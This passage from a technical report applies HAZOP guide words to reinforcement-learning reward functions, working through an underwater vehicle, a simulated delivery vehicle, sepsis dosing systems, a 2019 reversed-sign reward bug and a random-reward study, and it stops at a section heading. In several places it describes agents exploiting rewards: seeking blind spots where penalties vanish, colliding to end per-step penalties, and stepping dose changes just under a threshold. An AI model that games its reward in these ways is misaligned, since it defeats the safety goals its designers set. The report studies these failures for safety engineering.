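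Qi and colleagues call hazards at the lower two levels latent, because they cannot cause an accident directly. A wrong label, for example, can make the network less accurate, and the vehicle may then hit something the network failed to recognise. A reward function would fit at the lifecycle level for the same reason, since a weight with the wrong sign can do harm only after someone trains an agent with it and deploys that agent.

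These two worksheet rows, with shortened wording, come from different levels.

| Level and node | Deviation | Hazard | Cause | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System: data transmission from camera to classifier | No action | Erratic trajectory | The sensor briefly sends no data | Add acoustic guidance; keep the maximum safe distance when uncertain |
| Lifecycle: labelling | Wrong label | Low prediction accuracy | People make mistakes in labelling | Check the labels; require a minimum accuracy for critical objects |

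In the first row, the vehicle takes no action, so currents make it drift. The row arguably mixes up a cause and a deviation. The node is data transmission, so "no data" would be the natural deviation, and the vehicle's inaction would be a consequence.

Another lifecycle row is less informative because each column repeats the one before. Its deviation is a wrong hyperparameter setting, its latent hazard is an inappropriate hyperparameter, its cause is a user's mistake, and its mitigation is a sanity check. A reward team could easily write the same row about a weight ("wrong weight", "designer makes a mistake", "check the weight") and mistake it for analysis.

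A row from inside the model is much more useful. In it, a learning rate that is too high leads to a "dying ReLU" problem, in which some of the network's units get stuck with an output of 0. An engineer can check for these units and lower the learning rate. An equally useful row for a reward weight would give the value at which the best policy changes, such as 50 for the delivery robot's collision penalty.

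### Are new guide words necessary?

Researchers disagree about how well the standard guide words suit new kinds of system. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) describes unmodified HAZOP as unsuitable for automated vehicles, because the standard has no guide words for their particular tasks. Qi and colleagues expected most of the standard words to work for machine learning. They redefined three and added five. The last column of the table is this report's own attempt to apply each meaning to the delivery robot's collision term.

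| Guide word | Meaning in HILLS | Possible use for the collision term |
|---|---|---|
| Part of (redefined) | A structure, definition or setting is incomplete | The definition of a collision leaves out the robot's rear |
| Less (redefined) | There is less data | Engineers set the force threshold from only three recorded collisions |
| More (redefined) | There is a large amount of data | Thousands of recorded bumps against walls swamp the few against people |
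| Wrong (new) | A setting or data value is wrong | The weight is not −100 |
| Invalid (new) | A data value or flow is invalid and may conflict with another component | The sensor reports pounds and the threshold is in newtons |
| Incomplete (new) | A data value is incomplete | The reading gives the force but not its direction |
| Perturbed (new) | An outside attacker altered the data | Somebody tampers with the bumper |
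| Incapable (new) | People cannot label part of the data | Nobody can tell from the log whether the robot hit a person or a wall |

"Wrong" is a poor guide word for a reward weight because it does not specify a direction, so a team that writes "wrong weight" may consider a weight that is too small and forget one that is too large. "Incomplete" overlaps with "part of", and "invalid" is mostly a special case of "other than".

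The remaining two are more helpful. "Perturbed" directs attention to people who would gain from a false reading, and who can make several safeguards fail at once. "Incapable" raises the question of what the program does when it has no right answer. If the software records a 0 whenever it cannot classify a contact, unclear collisions carry no penalty. An agent that can make its collisions unclear then has a reason to do so.

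Among the vision team's extra words, "before/after" could be useful for tasks with several stages. Suppose a robot gets 10 points for closing its hatch after loading a parcel. If the reward condition does not check the order of these actions, the robot can get the points by closing the hatch while it is empty. "Early" and "late" would not easily reveal this flaw, because the robot still gets the points as soon as the hatch closes.

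Adding guide words also adds work. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, by contrast, used only five (omission, commission, early, late and value). For a reward term, it seems better to keep the basic seven plus "early" and "late", and to add "before/after" or "incapable" only where the task calls for it. Guiochet warns that too many guide words can harm a study, as can too few.

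### What the underwater study leaves open

Qi and colleagues did not compare their method with an ordinary HAZOP or any other technique on the same vehicle. Their worksheets show that the method can produce plausible rows about machine learning, but they don't show that it finds more hazards or takes less effort than other techniques.

They also tried to connect the levels. If the same guide word appears at two levels, as in "no action" and "no localisation", the analyst checks whether one deviation causes the other. This is difficult because, as they acknowledge, choosing guide words is "arguably a quite subjective activity". If one expert writes "no localisation" and another writes "invalid localisation" for the same failure, a search for matching words will miss the connection.

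The paper's second proposal is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect threats, causes and mitigations, and each item has a probability that depends on the items pointing to it. The probabilities in the example are illustrative. A real study would need experts to supply them, and how to do that in practice is still an open problem.

The project also used deep reinforcement learning to plan the vehicle's movements, but Qi and colleagues left this out of the paper for lack of space. None of their 11 nodes is a reward function. The paper's tables are extracts from a longer analysis in the project's public code repository, so the team may still have examined the planner's reward.

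### From a worksheet row to an error rate

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) take the analysis further in a longer article from the same project, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They start with the requirements for an inspection mission, in which the vehicle must not miss any important equipment, must avoid collisions, must keep a safe distance and must dock. One node in their HAZOP is the flow of data from object detection to obstacle avoidance and path planning. For this node, they list misclassification as the cause of "wrong value", and erratic navigation and collisions among its consequences.

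They then turn each finding into a chain of events and combine the chains into a fault tree. Working down the tree from a tolerable accident rate, they can calculate how often the network may misclassify an image. They define that error rate as follows:

$$\lambda = \int I(x)\,\mathrm{Op}(x)\,dx$$

Here $I(x)$ is 1 if the network misclassifies image $x$ and 0 otherwise. $\mathrm{Op}(x)$ is the operational profile, which describes how likely each image is to come next when the vehicle is in use. An error on a common image therefore counts for more than an error on a rare one.

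This calculation needs care if the network's output feeds a reward, because training can change the operational profile. Suppose the delivery robot's collision penalty depends on a camera and a network that recognises people. On the routes the engineers recorded, 0.2% of images come from a dark corridor. The network misclassifies half of those and makes no errors elsewhere, so $\lambda$ is 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001, or one error in 1,000 images. However, the robot receives no penalty for half its collisions in the corridor, which makes the corridor more attractive. If training leads the robot to spend half its time there, $\lambda$ rises to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is 250 times as high, even though the network hasn't changed.

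Dong and colleagues did not have this problem in their simulated vehicle because a conventional controller steered it along the planned path. For a reward term, engineers should measure the error rate again on images from the trained agent, and again each time they retrain it. The same applies to the blank walls and reflections in the vision checklist. An agent may learn to seek them out if they make a penalty disappear, whereas a stereo program encounters them only as often as they occur.

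A safeguard identified in the HAZOP can add a new requirement for the vehicle, so Dong and colleagues repeat the HAZOP with that requirement included. This step carries over directly to reward design, where a penalty added in response to a hazard is a new node with its own deviations.

### Choosing nodes for a reward

Other studies have divided their systems differently. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) examines a robot that assists with breast X-rays. Its unit of analysis is a "robotic service", which may include sensing, deciding and moving. The study of the dressing robot used 20 points in a flowchart of the robot's actions. Both used SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), a variant of HAZOP that concentrates on the flow of information, as the vision study did.

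The vision study suggests starting further upstream than the reward terms, though one node per term is the natural choice for a reward function. More than half of the study's locations lie outside the camera and the program. The formula for the collision term begins with the force on the bumper, but information can be lost before that point. The robot may hit somebody where it has no sensor, or a soft coat may absorb the impact. If the team adds the event and the measuring device as nodes, it will have to ask what a collision is and how the robot could have one without a reading, which it might not ask if it examined only the number $x$.

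The vision team's rule of recording a hazard where it first occurs would also shorten the worksheet. If tape covers the bumper, the input, the function's output and the penalty are all 0. Applying the guide words mechanically could produce three rows, but there is only one thing to fix, so the team should record it once, under the sensor.

HILLS suggests a node for how people set up and run the training. Several deviations of the collision weight belong there, including a weight left at 0 after a test and a training map with no collision weight. A team that checked only the formula would miss these, because the formula gives the correct weight of −100. If the team treats the training configuration as a node, it can look for similar mistakes in every term at once, for instance by having the program record all the weights at the start of each run.

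### The amount of work

It is hard to predict how long a study will take from the number of combinations. Zendel and colleagues needed a year for 884 combinations in their computer-vision study, while one of Guiochet's analysts considered 1,397 deviations in less than half a month. The 280 prompts for a ten-term reward would take nearly four months at the vision team's pace and about three days at the analyst's. This comparison is rough because the vision team's year is calendar time, which doesn't show how many hours each person worked. But the vision team had to cover any camera in any scene, and several people repeated the same work and discussed the differences. A study of one known robot has a much narrower scope, though Guiochet warns that the number of deviations can grow out of control if analysts go into too much detail.

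The effort may explain why such studies are uncommon. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) observe that developers of machine-learning products rarely use established hazard analysis, which is slow and depends on experienced safety engineers. They propose having large language models do part of the work while people oversee the critical steps. Their proposal is for a modified form of STPA, a method for finding unsafe control actions, but a HAZOP team could try the same division of labour. The team would still have to check the predicted consequences against calculated returns or a trained agent.

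Reusing a list also saves time. The vision team spent a year on a general list, so the experts in stereo vision could judge existing entries instead of inventing their own. They kept 289 of the 947 entries. Teams that write rewards could likewise share a general list of deviations and remove those that do not apply. They would still have to add deviations that depend on their own robot, such as those that arise because it can drive backwards.

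### Hazards that led to a new reward

Researchers have also used HAZOP for medical AI. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* cites a HAZOP-based analysis by Jia and colleagues as one of the studies that assess a whole system's risks and then derive safety requirements from those risks.

One medical study did change the reward, but it took its hazards from expert opinion and the medical literature. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* examines the AI Clinician, a reinforcement-learning system that recommends treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The researchers defined four hazards and identified unsafe scenarios, then added safety constraints to the reward and trained a modified version. This version was 12% less likely than human clinicians to suggest the dangerous decisions, and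 the researchers report no significant loss of performance.

This approach works well for dangers doctors can already describe. It does not show what else the altered reward might encourage, such as a treatment that falls just outside the definition of a dangerous decision but is almost as harmful. To look for such cases, the researchers could apply the guide word "part of" to each new constraint and ask which harmful decisions it fails to cover.

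## A delivery vehicle: from a HAZOP finding to a cost term, and a guide-word check of the result

Imrie and colleagues at the University of York turned a HAZOP finding into a reward term to demonstrate AMLAS-RL, a six-stage procedure for building a safety case. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. They adapted AMLAS-RL from Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), an older procedure for systems that learn from labelled examples. Their paper gives the requirements, reward and test results for a simulated delivery vehicle, so readers can apply the guide words to the reward and compare the resulting predictions with what the vehicle did.

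### The vehicle and its requirements

The vehicle has two driven wheels and carries goods to a destination. Eight unsafe zones, which could harm the goods, and one obstacle lie at random positions. Three rings of 16 range sensors detect the destination, the zones and the obstacle, and the policy receives only these 48 readings. The battery starts with 250 units of energy and loses one unit at every step, whatever the vehicle does, so a mission can last at most 250 steps.

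The team's HAZOP found that about 20 steps or more in unsafe zones, added up over a mission, could put the goods at substantial risk. The paper reports this in one sentence without a worksheet, but "more" applied to "time in unsafe zones" would lead to it. The team also considered what happens after a breakdown. Operators can recover a vehicle that has stopped, but a damaged one puts them at risk. These considerations led to three safety requirements:

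- **SR1:** the vehicle reaches its destination with energy left on at least 60% of missions.
- **SR2:** the vehicle is not in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 steps.
- **SR3:** the vehicle hits the obstacle on at most 10% of missions.

The HAZOP counted unsafe steps cumulatively, but requirement SR2 leaves out that word. Read literally, SR2 would allow three visits of 15 steps each, which would put the goods at risk for 45 steps. The team's tests add up the steps over each mission, so the engineers evidently understood the intent.

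### The reward and the test results

The reward combines progress towards the goal with a cost:

$$R_t = r_t - c_t, \qquad r_t = \beta\,(D_{t-1} - D_t)$$

$D_t$ is the distance to the goal at step $t$. In the paper, $c_t$ is −0.1 when the vehicle is in an unsafe zone, −10 when it hits the obstacle, and presumably 0 otherwise. The reward therefore has three terms, one each for progress, zones and collisions.

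$\beta$ is an ordinary weight, because the source code in Safety-Gymnasium's *Task Example* multiplies every change in distance by the same fixed number. Imrie and colleagues misleadingly call $\beta$ a discount factor. The formula and the phrase both appear in Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, a documentation page for the simulator they used.

The team trained the vehicle for 500 episodes. Each ended when the vehicle reached the goal, hit the obstacle or completed 500 steps. The developers then ran 1,000 test trials with the 250-unit battery. A separate verification team planned 500 more random trials and 250 targeted ones, in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also used 5,000 trials to build a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle and calculated the same quantities from that model.

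| Measure | Requirement | Internal test | General verification | Targeted verification | Probabilistic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal with energy left | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 on any mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle failed SR1 and SR2 in the targeted trials, and Imrie and colleagues concluded that the team should revisit its training and test plans. The results put the success rate at about 60% but don't show whether it is above or below the SR1 limit. A vehicle with a true success rate of exactly 60% would usually score between 57% and 63% in 1,000 trials and between 54% and 66% in 250. The internal collision figure is slightly odd, because 7.56% of 1,000 trials is not a whole number of collisions.

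### The worksheet

The guide-word pass below is original analysis, not part of the paper. It needs a few numbers that Imrie and colleagues do not give. Their setup matches the first level of the simulator's Goal task, with eight zones, one obstacle and 48 readings. In that task, everything starts inside a square with sides of 3, taken here as metres. Two random points in that square are about 1.6 metres apart on average and at most 4.2. The calculations below assume this square and $\beta = 1$, and ignore discounting unless stated otherwise.

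The worksheet keeps the 12 most informative of the 84 prompts for a three-term reward.

| Term and parameter | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress: weight | Less: β is too small | Nobody compared β with the penalties | Parking outside the zones scores higher than driving | Success count during training | Calculate the return of a parked vehicle |
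| Progress: function | Part of: approaching pays, arriving adds nothing | The formula has no arrival bonus | Stopping just short of the goal costs almost nothing | The simulator's own bonus, if the team kept it | Add a bonus, or print the existing one |
| Progress: weight | Other than: β shrinks with time | An engineer takes "discount factor" literally | A vehicle rebuilt from the paper trains on a different reward | None | Call β a weight and give its value |
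| Zone: weight | Reverse: unsafe steps raise the return | The formula has two minus signs | The vehicle waits in a zone | Record of unsafe steps | Put the vehicle in a zone and read the reward |
| Zone: weight | Less: 0.1 is too small | Nobody derived the weight from the 20-step limit | If there is no way round, the vehicle may accept more than 20 unsafe steps | Average unsafe steps in tests | Calculate when crossing pays |
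| Zone: function | Part of: the term ignores the limit per mission | Every unsafe step costs the same | One mission with 100 unsafe steps costs as much as ten with 10 | None, since tests report an average | Count the missions over 20 steps |
| Zone: condition | Less: counting stops too early | The trial ends when the battery is empty | Goods stranded in a zone stay there uncounted | None | Record where each vehicle stops |
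| Collision: weight | None: the penalty is 0 | The simulator's default cost ignores this obstacle | The vehicle takes more risks near the obstacle | A collision ends the episode, so the vehicle loses further progress | Read the reward after a collision |
| Collision: weight | Reverse: a collision raises the return | The formula has two minus signs | The vehicle drives at the obstacle | Collision count | Same test as for "none" |
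| Collision: weight | More: 10 is too large | The penalty exceeds the reward for the longest trip | The vehicle stays parked if an average trip carries a collision risk above about 15% | Success count during training | Compare several weights |
| Collision: function | Less: a limit clips the penalty | The simulator limits the size of rewards | Raising the penalty to 20 has no effect | None | Read the reward after changing the weight |
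| Collision: input | Part of: only the vehicle's centre counts | The formula measures distance from one point | A corner hits the obstacle without a penalty | None in the formula | Detect contact instead of distance |

Two of the collision rows come from the simulator rather than the formula. Its Goal task includes the same kind of obstacle, a vase, but does not penalise the agent for hitting it at this level. The York team therefore had to add the collision penalty, and could have left it at 0 by accident. Safety-Gymnasium also clips rewards at 10 by default, as a last resort against errors in the simulated physics. If the team's penalty passes through this clip, raising the penalty might have no effect, and an engineer could spend a long time finding out why.

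### Two minus signs

The formula subtracts $c_t$, which is negative, so taken literally it rewards the vehicle for every violation of the safety requirements. A collision adds 10 to the reward and each unsafe step adds 0.1. Waiting in a zone for a whole 500-step training episode would give a return of 50, and waiting until the episode was nearly over and then hitting the obstacle would give almost 60. A direct delivery would give at most 4.2, plus 0.1 for each unsafe step on the way.

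The minus signs are in the paper's PDF. Imrie and colleagues have posted only one version of the preprint, dated July 8, 2025, so no later version corrects them.

The vehicle's behaviour suggests a slip in the notation, not in the code. During training, successful missions accumulated much faster than collisions. In the internal test, the vehicle reached the goal about eight times as often as it hit the obstacle. If collisions had earned a reward of 10, an agent that learned to make deliveries for about 1.6 would probably have learned to collide as well. It would also have spent far more than 16 steps in the zones if each step there had earned a reward of 0.1.

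An error that does no harm in a paper can still harm a later project, because other engineers may copy the formula. To apply "Reverse" here, someone only has to put the simulated vehicle in a zone, read one number and check its sign.

The paper's verification formulas contain a similar slip. Imrie and colleagues use the label 2 for a collision and 3 for reaching the goal. Their first formula requires outcome 2 on at least 60% of missions, and their second allows outcome 3 on at most 10%. As printed, the check passes only if the vehicle collides on most missions and rarely reaches the goal. The reported results (60.4% arrivals and 5.8% collisions) suggest that the software used the right labels.

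The two slips would be more dangerous together than alone, because the reward could train a vehicle to hit the obstacle and that behavior would pass the verification formulas. A team should therefore apply "reverse" to its tests as well as its reward terms, and have someone watch a few missions without relying on the tests or the reward.

### When crossing a zone pays

From here on, we assume that the penalties have the intended signs. One collision carries the same penalty as 100 unsafe steps, so a 1% risk of collision has the same expected penalty as one unsafe step. Whether these weights are too high or too low depends on what the vehicle gains by entering a zone.

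The progress rewards cancel in the same way as shaping rewards, leaving only the first and last distances:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta\,(D_{t-1} - D_t) = \beta\,(D_0 - D_T)$$

A vehicle that starts 2 metres from the goal and reaches it collects 2, whether it drives straight or takes a long detour. Driving through a zone for $n$ steps lowers the return by $0.1n$, which a detour around the zone avoids. Without discounting, crossing a zone therefore always gives a lower return than going round it, if the vehicle can go round and still arrive before the episode ends.

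If there is no way round, the vehicle must either cross or stay where it is. With $d$ metres of progress still to gain, crossing gives a higher return when $0.1n < d$, or $n < 10d$. At 2 metres, the vehicle would cross even if that took 19 unsafe steps, which happens to be within the 20-step limit. At 3 metres, it would cross even if that took 29, which breaks the limit. Raising the weight would prevent this but would also make the vehicle abandon more deliveries.

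Discounting reduces the value of delayed progress, so a short crossing can yield a higher return than an available detour. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the remaining progress is worth 1 after discounting. A detour that adds 20 steps reduces this to 0.82, so the vehicle gains 0.18 by crossing, enough to offset the penalty for one unsafe step. A detour that adds 50 steps reduces it to 0.61, so the vehicle gains 0.39 by crossing, enough to offset the penalty for three. Under this reward, a well-trained vehicle would occasionally cut the corner of a zone but seldom drive through the middle.

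The trained vehicle averaged 15.94 unsafe steps per mission, about as many as if it had ignored the zones. Eight circles of radius 0.2 metres cover about 11% of the square. Successful missions took 89 steps on average, and missions that ran out of energy took 250. Since collisions could happen at any step, the average trial in the internal test lasted between 134 and 153 steps. A vehicle that spent 11% of that time in the zones would have 15 to 17 unsafe steps per mission.

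This estimate is rough, since vehicles can leave the square and some parts of it are busier than others. But it suggests that the zone term had little effect on the policy. If so, the problem may be that 500 episodes were too few for the vehicle to learn to avoid the zones, rather than the weight of 0.1. The team could find out by deliberately applying "none", training a second vehicle with a zone weight of 0 and comparing the two. If both spend about 16 steps in the zones, the penalty from the HAZOP has not yet had any effect.

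The returns also suggest that the vehicle had more to learn, or that the printed reward is incomplete. Average penalties in the internal test were 1.59 for the zones and 0.76 for collisions, or 2.35 in total. An average trip earns at most about 1.6 for progress, so the trained vehicle's average return would be around −0.8 or lower, while a vehicle parked outside the zones would get 0.

With $\beta$ above about 1.5, driving could yield more reward than parking. An arrival bonus could have the same effect, and the simulator normally includes one. *SB-TRPO* (2025), a paper on a training method for safe reinforcement learning, describes the simulator's progress reward as guidance that supplements the reward for completing the task. If the York team kept the arrival bonus, its reward has a fourth term that the printed formula omits, and a team working from the formula would never study it.

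### A limit and an average

The HAZOP finding concerns one load of goods on one mission. The zone term adds a penalty of 0.1 for every unsafe step, so the 21st adds no more than the first. The total penalty is 10 for ten missions with 10 unsafe steps each, and also for nine missions with none and one with 100. The first group never breaks the limit, whereas the second probably ruins one load. Because training maximises the average return, the zone term does not steer the agent towards the first group.

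The test results have the same weakness. An average of 15.94 is below 20, but it does not show that each mission stayed below 20. If 80% of missions had 5 unsafe steps and 20% had 60, the average would be 16, yet a fifth of missions would exceed the limit. In the worst case, about 76% of missions could have 21 unsafe steps and the rest none, with the same average of about 16. The targeted result is clearer, since an average of 23.48 means that some missions exceeded the limit.

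The team could easily report the share of missions with more than 20 unsafe steps, because it already recorded the time each mission spent in the zones. Changing the reward is harder. A designer could set no penalty for the first 15 unsafe steps and a large one for each unsafe step after that, but the policy would then need the number of unsafe steps so far as an input, and the 48 sensor readings don't include it.

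Imrie and colleagues also mention a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises its reward while keeping a separate total of costs below a threshold. The designer could then set the threshold to 20 directly instead of choosing a weight. However, in the form they describe, the threshold applies to the expected cost, which is again an average over missions.

### The missing energy term

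SR1 requires the vehicle to arrive with energy left, but none of the three terms depends on energy. A team that takes one term at a time as its node therefore has no node where it would ask what happens if the energy penalty is too small, reversed or absent. Someone might still find the problem by applying "more" to the condition of the progress term, which would mean that the term rewards progress on too many steps. It does reward progress after step 250, when a real vehicle's battery would be flat. But the reward formula doesn't mention a battery, so the prompt helps only someone who already has the energy limit in mind.

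Running out of energy was probably the vehicle's biggest problem. A test trial ends when the vehicle arrives, hits the obstacle or runs out of energy. In the internal test, 60.2% arrived and 7.56% collided, so about 32% must have run out of energy. The same subtraction gives about 34% in the general verification trials and 35% in the targeted ones. Vehicles ran out of energy more than four times as often as they hit the obstacle, but SR1 allows this because up to 40% of missions can fail.

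The training setup makes the omission worse. Episodes lasted up to 500 steps, twice the battery's life, because the team wanted the vehicle to explore more. Training counted an arrival at step 400 as a success, although in use the battery would already be dead. The vehicle also cannot observe its battery level, so it cannot learn to hurry as the battery runs down.

The missing term may not be the whole explanation, because some of these vehicles might never have arrived, however long the battery lasted. The developers could check this by repeating the trials with a 500-unit battery. If most of the stranded vehicles arrive between steps 250 and 500, they are too slow and a reward for speed should help. If they don't arrive at all, they need more training or better steering.

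Adding an energy term also needs care. Energy falls by one unit per step regardless of what the vehicle does, so an energy penalty is a constant penalty per step, and hitting the obstacle is one way to end it. At 0.05 per step, a vehicle that cannot find the goal loses 25 over a 500-step episode, whereas an immediate collision loses it only 10. To avoid this, the penalty has to stay below about 0.02 per step, or below 0.04 if training episodes end at 250 steps. Shortening the episodes and adding the battery level to the inputs would be a safer first change, since neither creates a new incentive to collide.

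### Requirements beside the terms

The team can find this kind of gap by splitting every requirement into parts and making a table that lists the term for each part. An empty cell means that no term in the reward deals with that part.

| Part of a requirement | Reward term | Can the policy observe it? | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR1: reach the destination | Progress | Yes | Approaching pays, but arriving adds nothing in the printed formula |
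| SR1: have energy left | None | No | Training also allows 500 steps on a 250-step battery |
| SR2: avoid unsafe steps | Zone | Yes | None |
| SR2: stay within 20 steps per mission | None | No | The 21st step costs the same as the first |
| SR3: avoid the obstacle | Collision | Yes | None |

It helps to split the requirements before filling in the second column. If SR1 had only one row, the team could write "progress" beside it and move on, because the progress term does deal with reaching the destination.

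That may be close to what happened. In the second stage of AMLAS-RL, the engineers consider how to encode each safety requirement in the reward. Imrie and colleagues classed SR2 and SR3 as violations that conflict with reaching the goal, and passed them on to the engineers who would write the reward. They did not do the same for SR1, reasoning that it does not oppose the main objective. A faster vehicle does satisfy both SR1 and the main objective, but the progress term has the same total for a slow arrival as for a fast one, so without discounting it does not reward arriving sooner.

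The table takes a few minutes and requires no training runs, so a team should fill it in before applying any guide words. The column on what the policy can observe is also useful, because training can't teach the vehicle to respond to a battery level or a count of unsafe steps that it doesn't receive.

A comparison with the requirements can only find problems that the written requirements cover. In discussing deployment, Imrie and colleagues note that the vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries the goods. None of the three requirements mentions the direction of travel, so the table would have no row for it. The team planned to watch for such behaviour after deployment. They could also have applied "other than" to the whole task, to look for different ways the vehicle could reach the goal.

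### A hazard analysis that changed training without changing the reward

Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, took another route from hazard analysis to training. They studied a reinforcement-learning system that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant applied SHARD, the HAZOP variant for information flows, to the delivery of vasopressors. They used the guide words omission, commission, early, late and incorrect.

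Under "Incorrect", the team identified three hazards: the wrong drug, the wrong dose, and a sudden change between two consecutive doses. The third is easy to miss because each dose can be reasonable on its own. A sharp drop can cause dangerously low blood pressure, and a sharp rise can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. The team then worked backwards through the clinical workflow and listed 19 possible causes, from a kinked line to a reward function that was too coarse.

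The researchers counted a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute as sudden. They used the records of 2,160 patients to compare the system's recommendations with what clinicians had done. The clinicians had made at least one sudden change for 3% of the patients, and the original policy would have made at least one for 35%.

Jia and colleagues responded by giving the policy a new input, the change from the previous dose, for the same reason that the delivery vehicle's policy needs the battery level as an input. They also added a penalty for sudden dose changes to the training loss, the number that the algorithm reduces when it adjusts the neural network. They call the loss a "cost function", but it is separate from the reward, which they left unchanged in this step. With both additions, the share of patients with a sudden dose change fell from 35% to 8%.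 Because they introduced both at once, the result does not show how much each contributed.

The guide word "Part of" exposes a gap in the new penalty. The system chooses among five dose levels, which the researchers represent by the medians 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. A jump from the lowest level to the highest is a change of 0.786, which exceeds the threshold, but a jump from the second-lowest to the highest is only 0.746, which does not. A policy could therefore avoid the penalty by giving a tiny dose before jumping to the maximum, although the effect on the patient would be nearly the same. The evaluation uses the same threshold, so it would miss these jumps too. Counting them separately in the recommendations for the 2,160 patients would show whether the policy had become gentler or had only moved some of its jumps just below the threshold.

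## Reversed and random rewards in language-model training

The delivery vehicle's reward had a reversed sign in print, but apparently not in the code. In 2019, a team at OpenAI did train a language model on a reward with a reversed sign, and the model learned to write the kind of text its human raters scored lowest. In 2025, other researchers rewarded a mathematics model at random, and its test score rose by more than 20 percentage points. The guide words "reverse" and "none" make these two deviations easy to find, but their consequences are much harder to predict.

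### The 2019 sign error

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or part of a word) according to probabilities learned from existing text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, to continue book excerpts in a positive tone. Raters saw four continuations of each excerpt and picked the most positive and happy one. The team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices and used its score as a reward.

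The score was not enough by itself. When the team trained a model on an automatic sentiment score with no other term, it produced gibberish such as "easily easily easily". They therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the excerpt, $y$ is the continuation and $r$ is the reward model's score. The original model writes $y$ with probability $\rho$, and the model in training writes it with probability $\pi$. If training has made a continuation ten times as likely, the penalty is $2.3\beta$. The raters judged only tone, so the team relied on this penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

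A code reorganisation introduced a bug that reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. The researchers had told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, however cheerful it was. With the reward reversed, the model soon wrote nothing but explicit text, even after innocent excerpts. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

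### Why the text stayed fluent

Reversing both terms of the formula would give $-r + \beta \log(\pi/\rho)$, which encourages the model to drift from $\rho$ and so would not produce fluent text. Ziegler and colleagues remark that a reversed reward usually produces incoherent text, perhaps because code that reverses the total reward also reverses the penalty. Their bug most plausibly reversed the penalty a second time, restoring its proper sign while the score stayed reversed.

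An example with invented numbers shows why the signs matter. Suppose the original model writes cheerful text 10% of the time, plain text almost 90%, explicit text 0.1%, and gibberish once in a trillion attempts. The reward model scores these at 2, 0, −4 and −5, and $\beta$ is 0.4. A model that always writes one kind of text has a drift of $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the original probability of that kind. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives a drift term of 0.9 for cheerful text, 2.8 for explicit text and 11.1 for gibberish.

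| Signs in the code | Cheerful | Plain | Explicit | Gibberish | Best of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score added, drift subtracted (intended) | 1.1 | 0 | −6.8 | −16.1 | Cheerful |
| Score subtracted, drift subtracted | −2.9 | 0 | 1.2 | −6.1 | Explicit |
| Score added, drift added | 2.9 | 0 | −1.2 | 6.1 | Gibberish |
| Score subtracted, drift added | −1.1 | 0 | 6.8 | 16.1 | Gibberish |

Only the second row matches what happened. Gibberish scores even lower than explicit text, so the reversed score favours it, but the drift penalty rules it out. If only the penalty had been reversed, as in the third row, anyone who glanced at a sample would have seen that something was broken. The actual fault was harder to detect automatically because the output would have passed a fluency test.

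To fill in the consequence column for "reverse", a team should therefore ask which outputs the term scores lowest and which of those the other terms still allow. Here, the instruction about explicit text was a safeguard, but reversing the score rewarded the model for producing that text.

Both the paper and OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), suggest a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the assembly line. That would have let any rater halt the training. The raters' form only let them pick the best of four continuations, even if all four were unacceptable.

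### Rewarding a mathematics model at random

Many developers now train language models on problems with known answers. A program gives a reward of 1 if the model's final answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced this reward with increasingly poor substitutes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, and tested it on the 500 problems in MATH-500. Before this training, it solved 49.4% of them. The guide words in the table were added by this report and do not come from the paper.

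| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Closest guide word | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | It matches the known answer | No deviation | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | It matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | Other than: a guessed answer key | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | It matches a common answer that is known to be wrong | Other than: a wrong answer key | 24.1 |
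| Random | A virtual coin toss comes up heads | None: the input carries no signal | 21.4 |
| Format | It puts a final answer in a box, right or wrong | Other than: the layout replaces the answer | 13.8 |

The researchers also varied the chance of a random reward. Chances of 70%, 50%, 30% and 0.1% all eventually led to gains of 15 to 20 points. With a chance of 0, the model did not change. Both a coin toss and a constant 0 count as "none" because neither depends on the answer, but only the coin toss raised the score, by about 20 points.

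Among the other models, OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only when the rewards were based on correct answers. Meta's Llama models gained little from the random and incorrect rewards, and some got worse. Even the Qwen model's gains were smaller on AIME 2025, a competition whose problems were written after the model's training data was collected. The substitute rewards changed its score there by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and 4.5 points is little more than one of the competition's 30 problems.

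### How a coin toss can change a model

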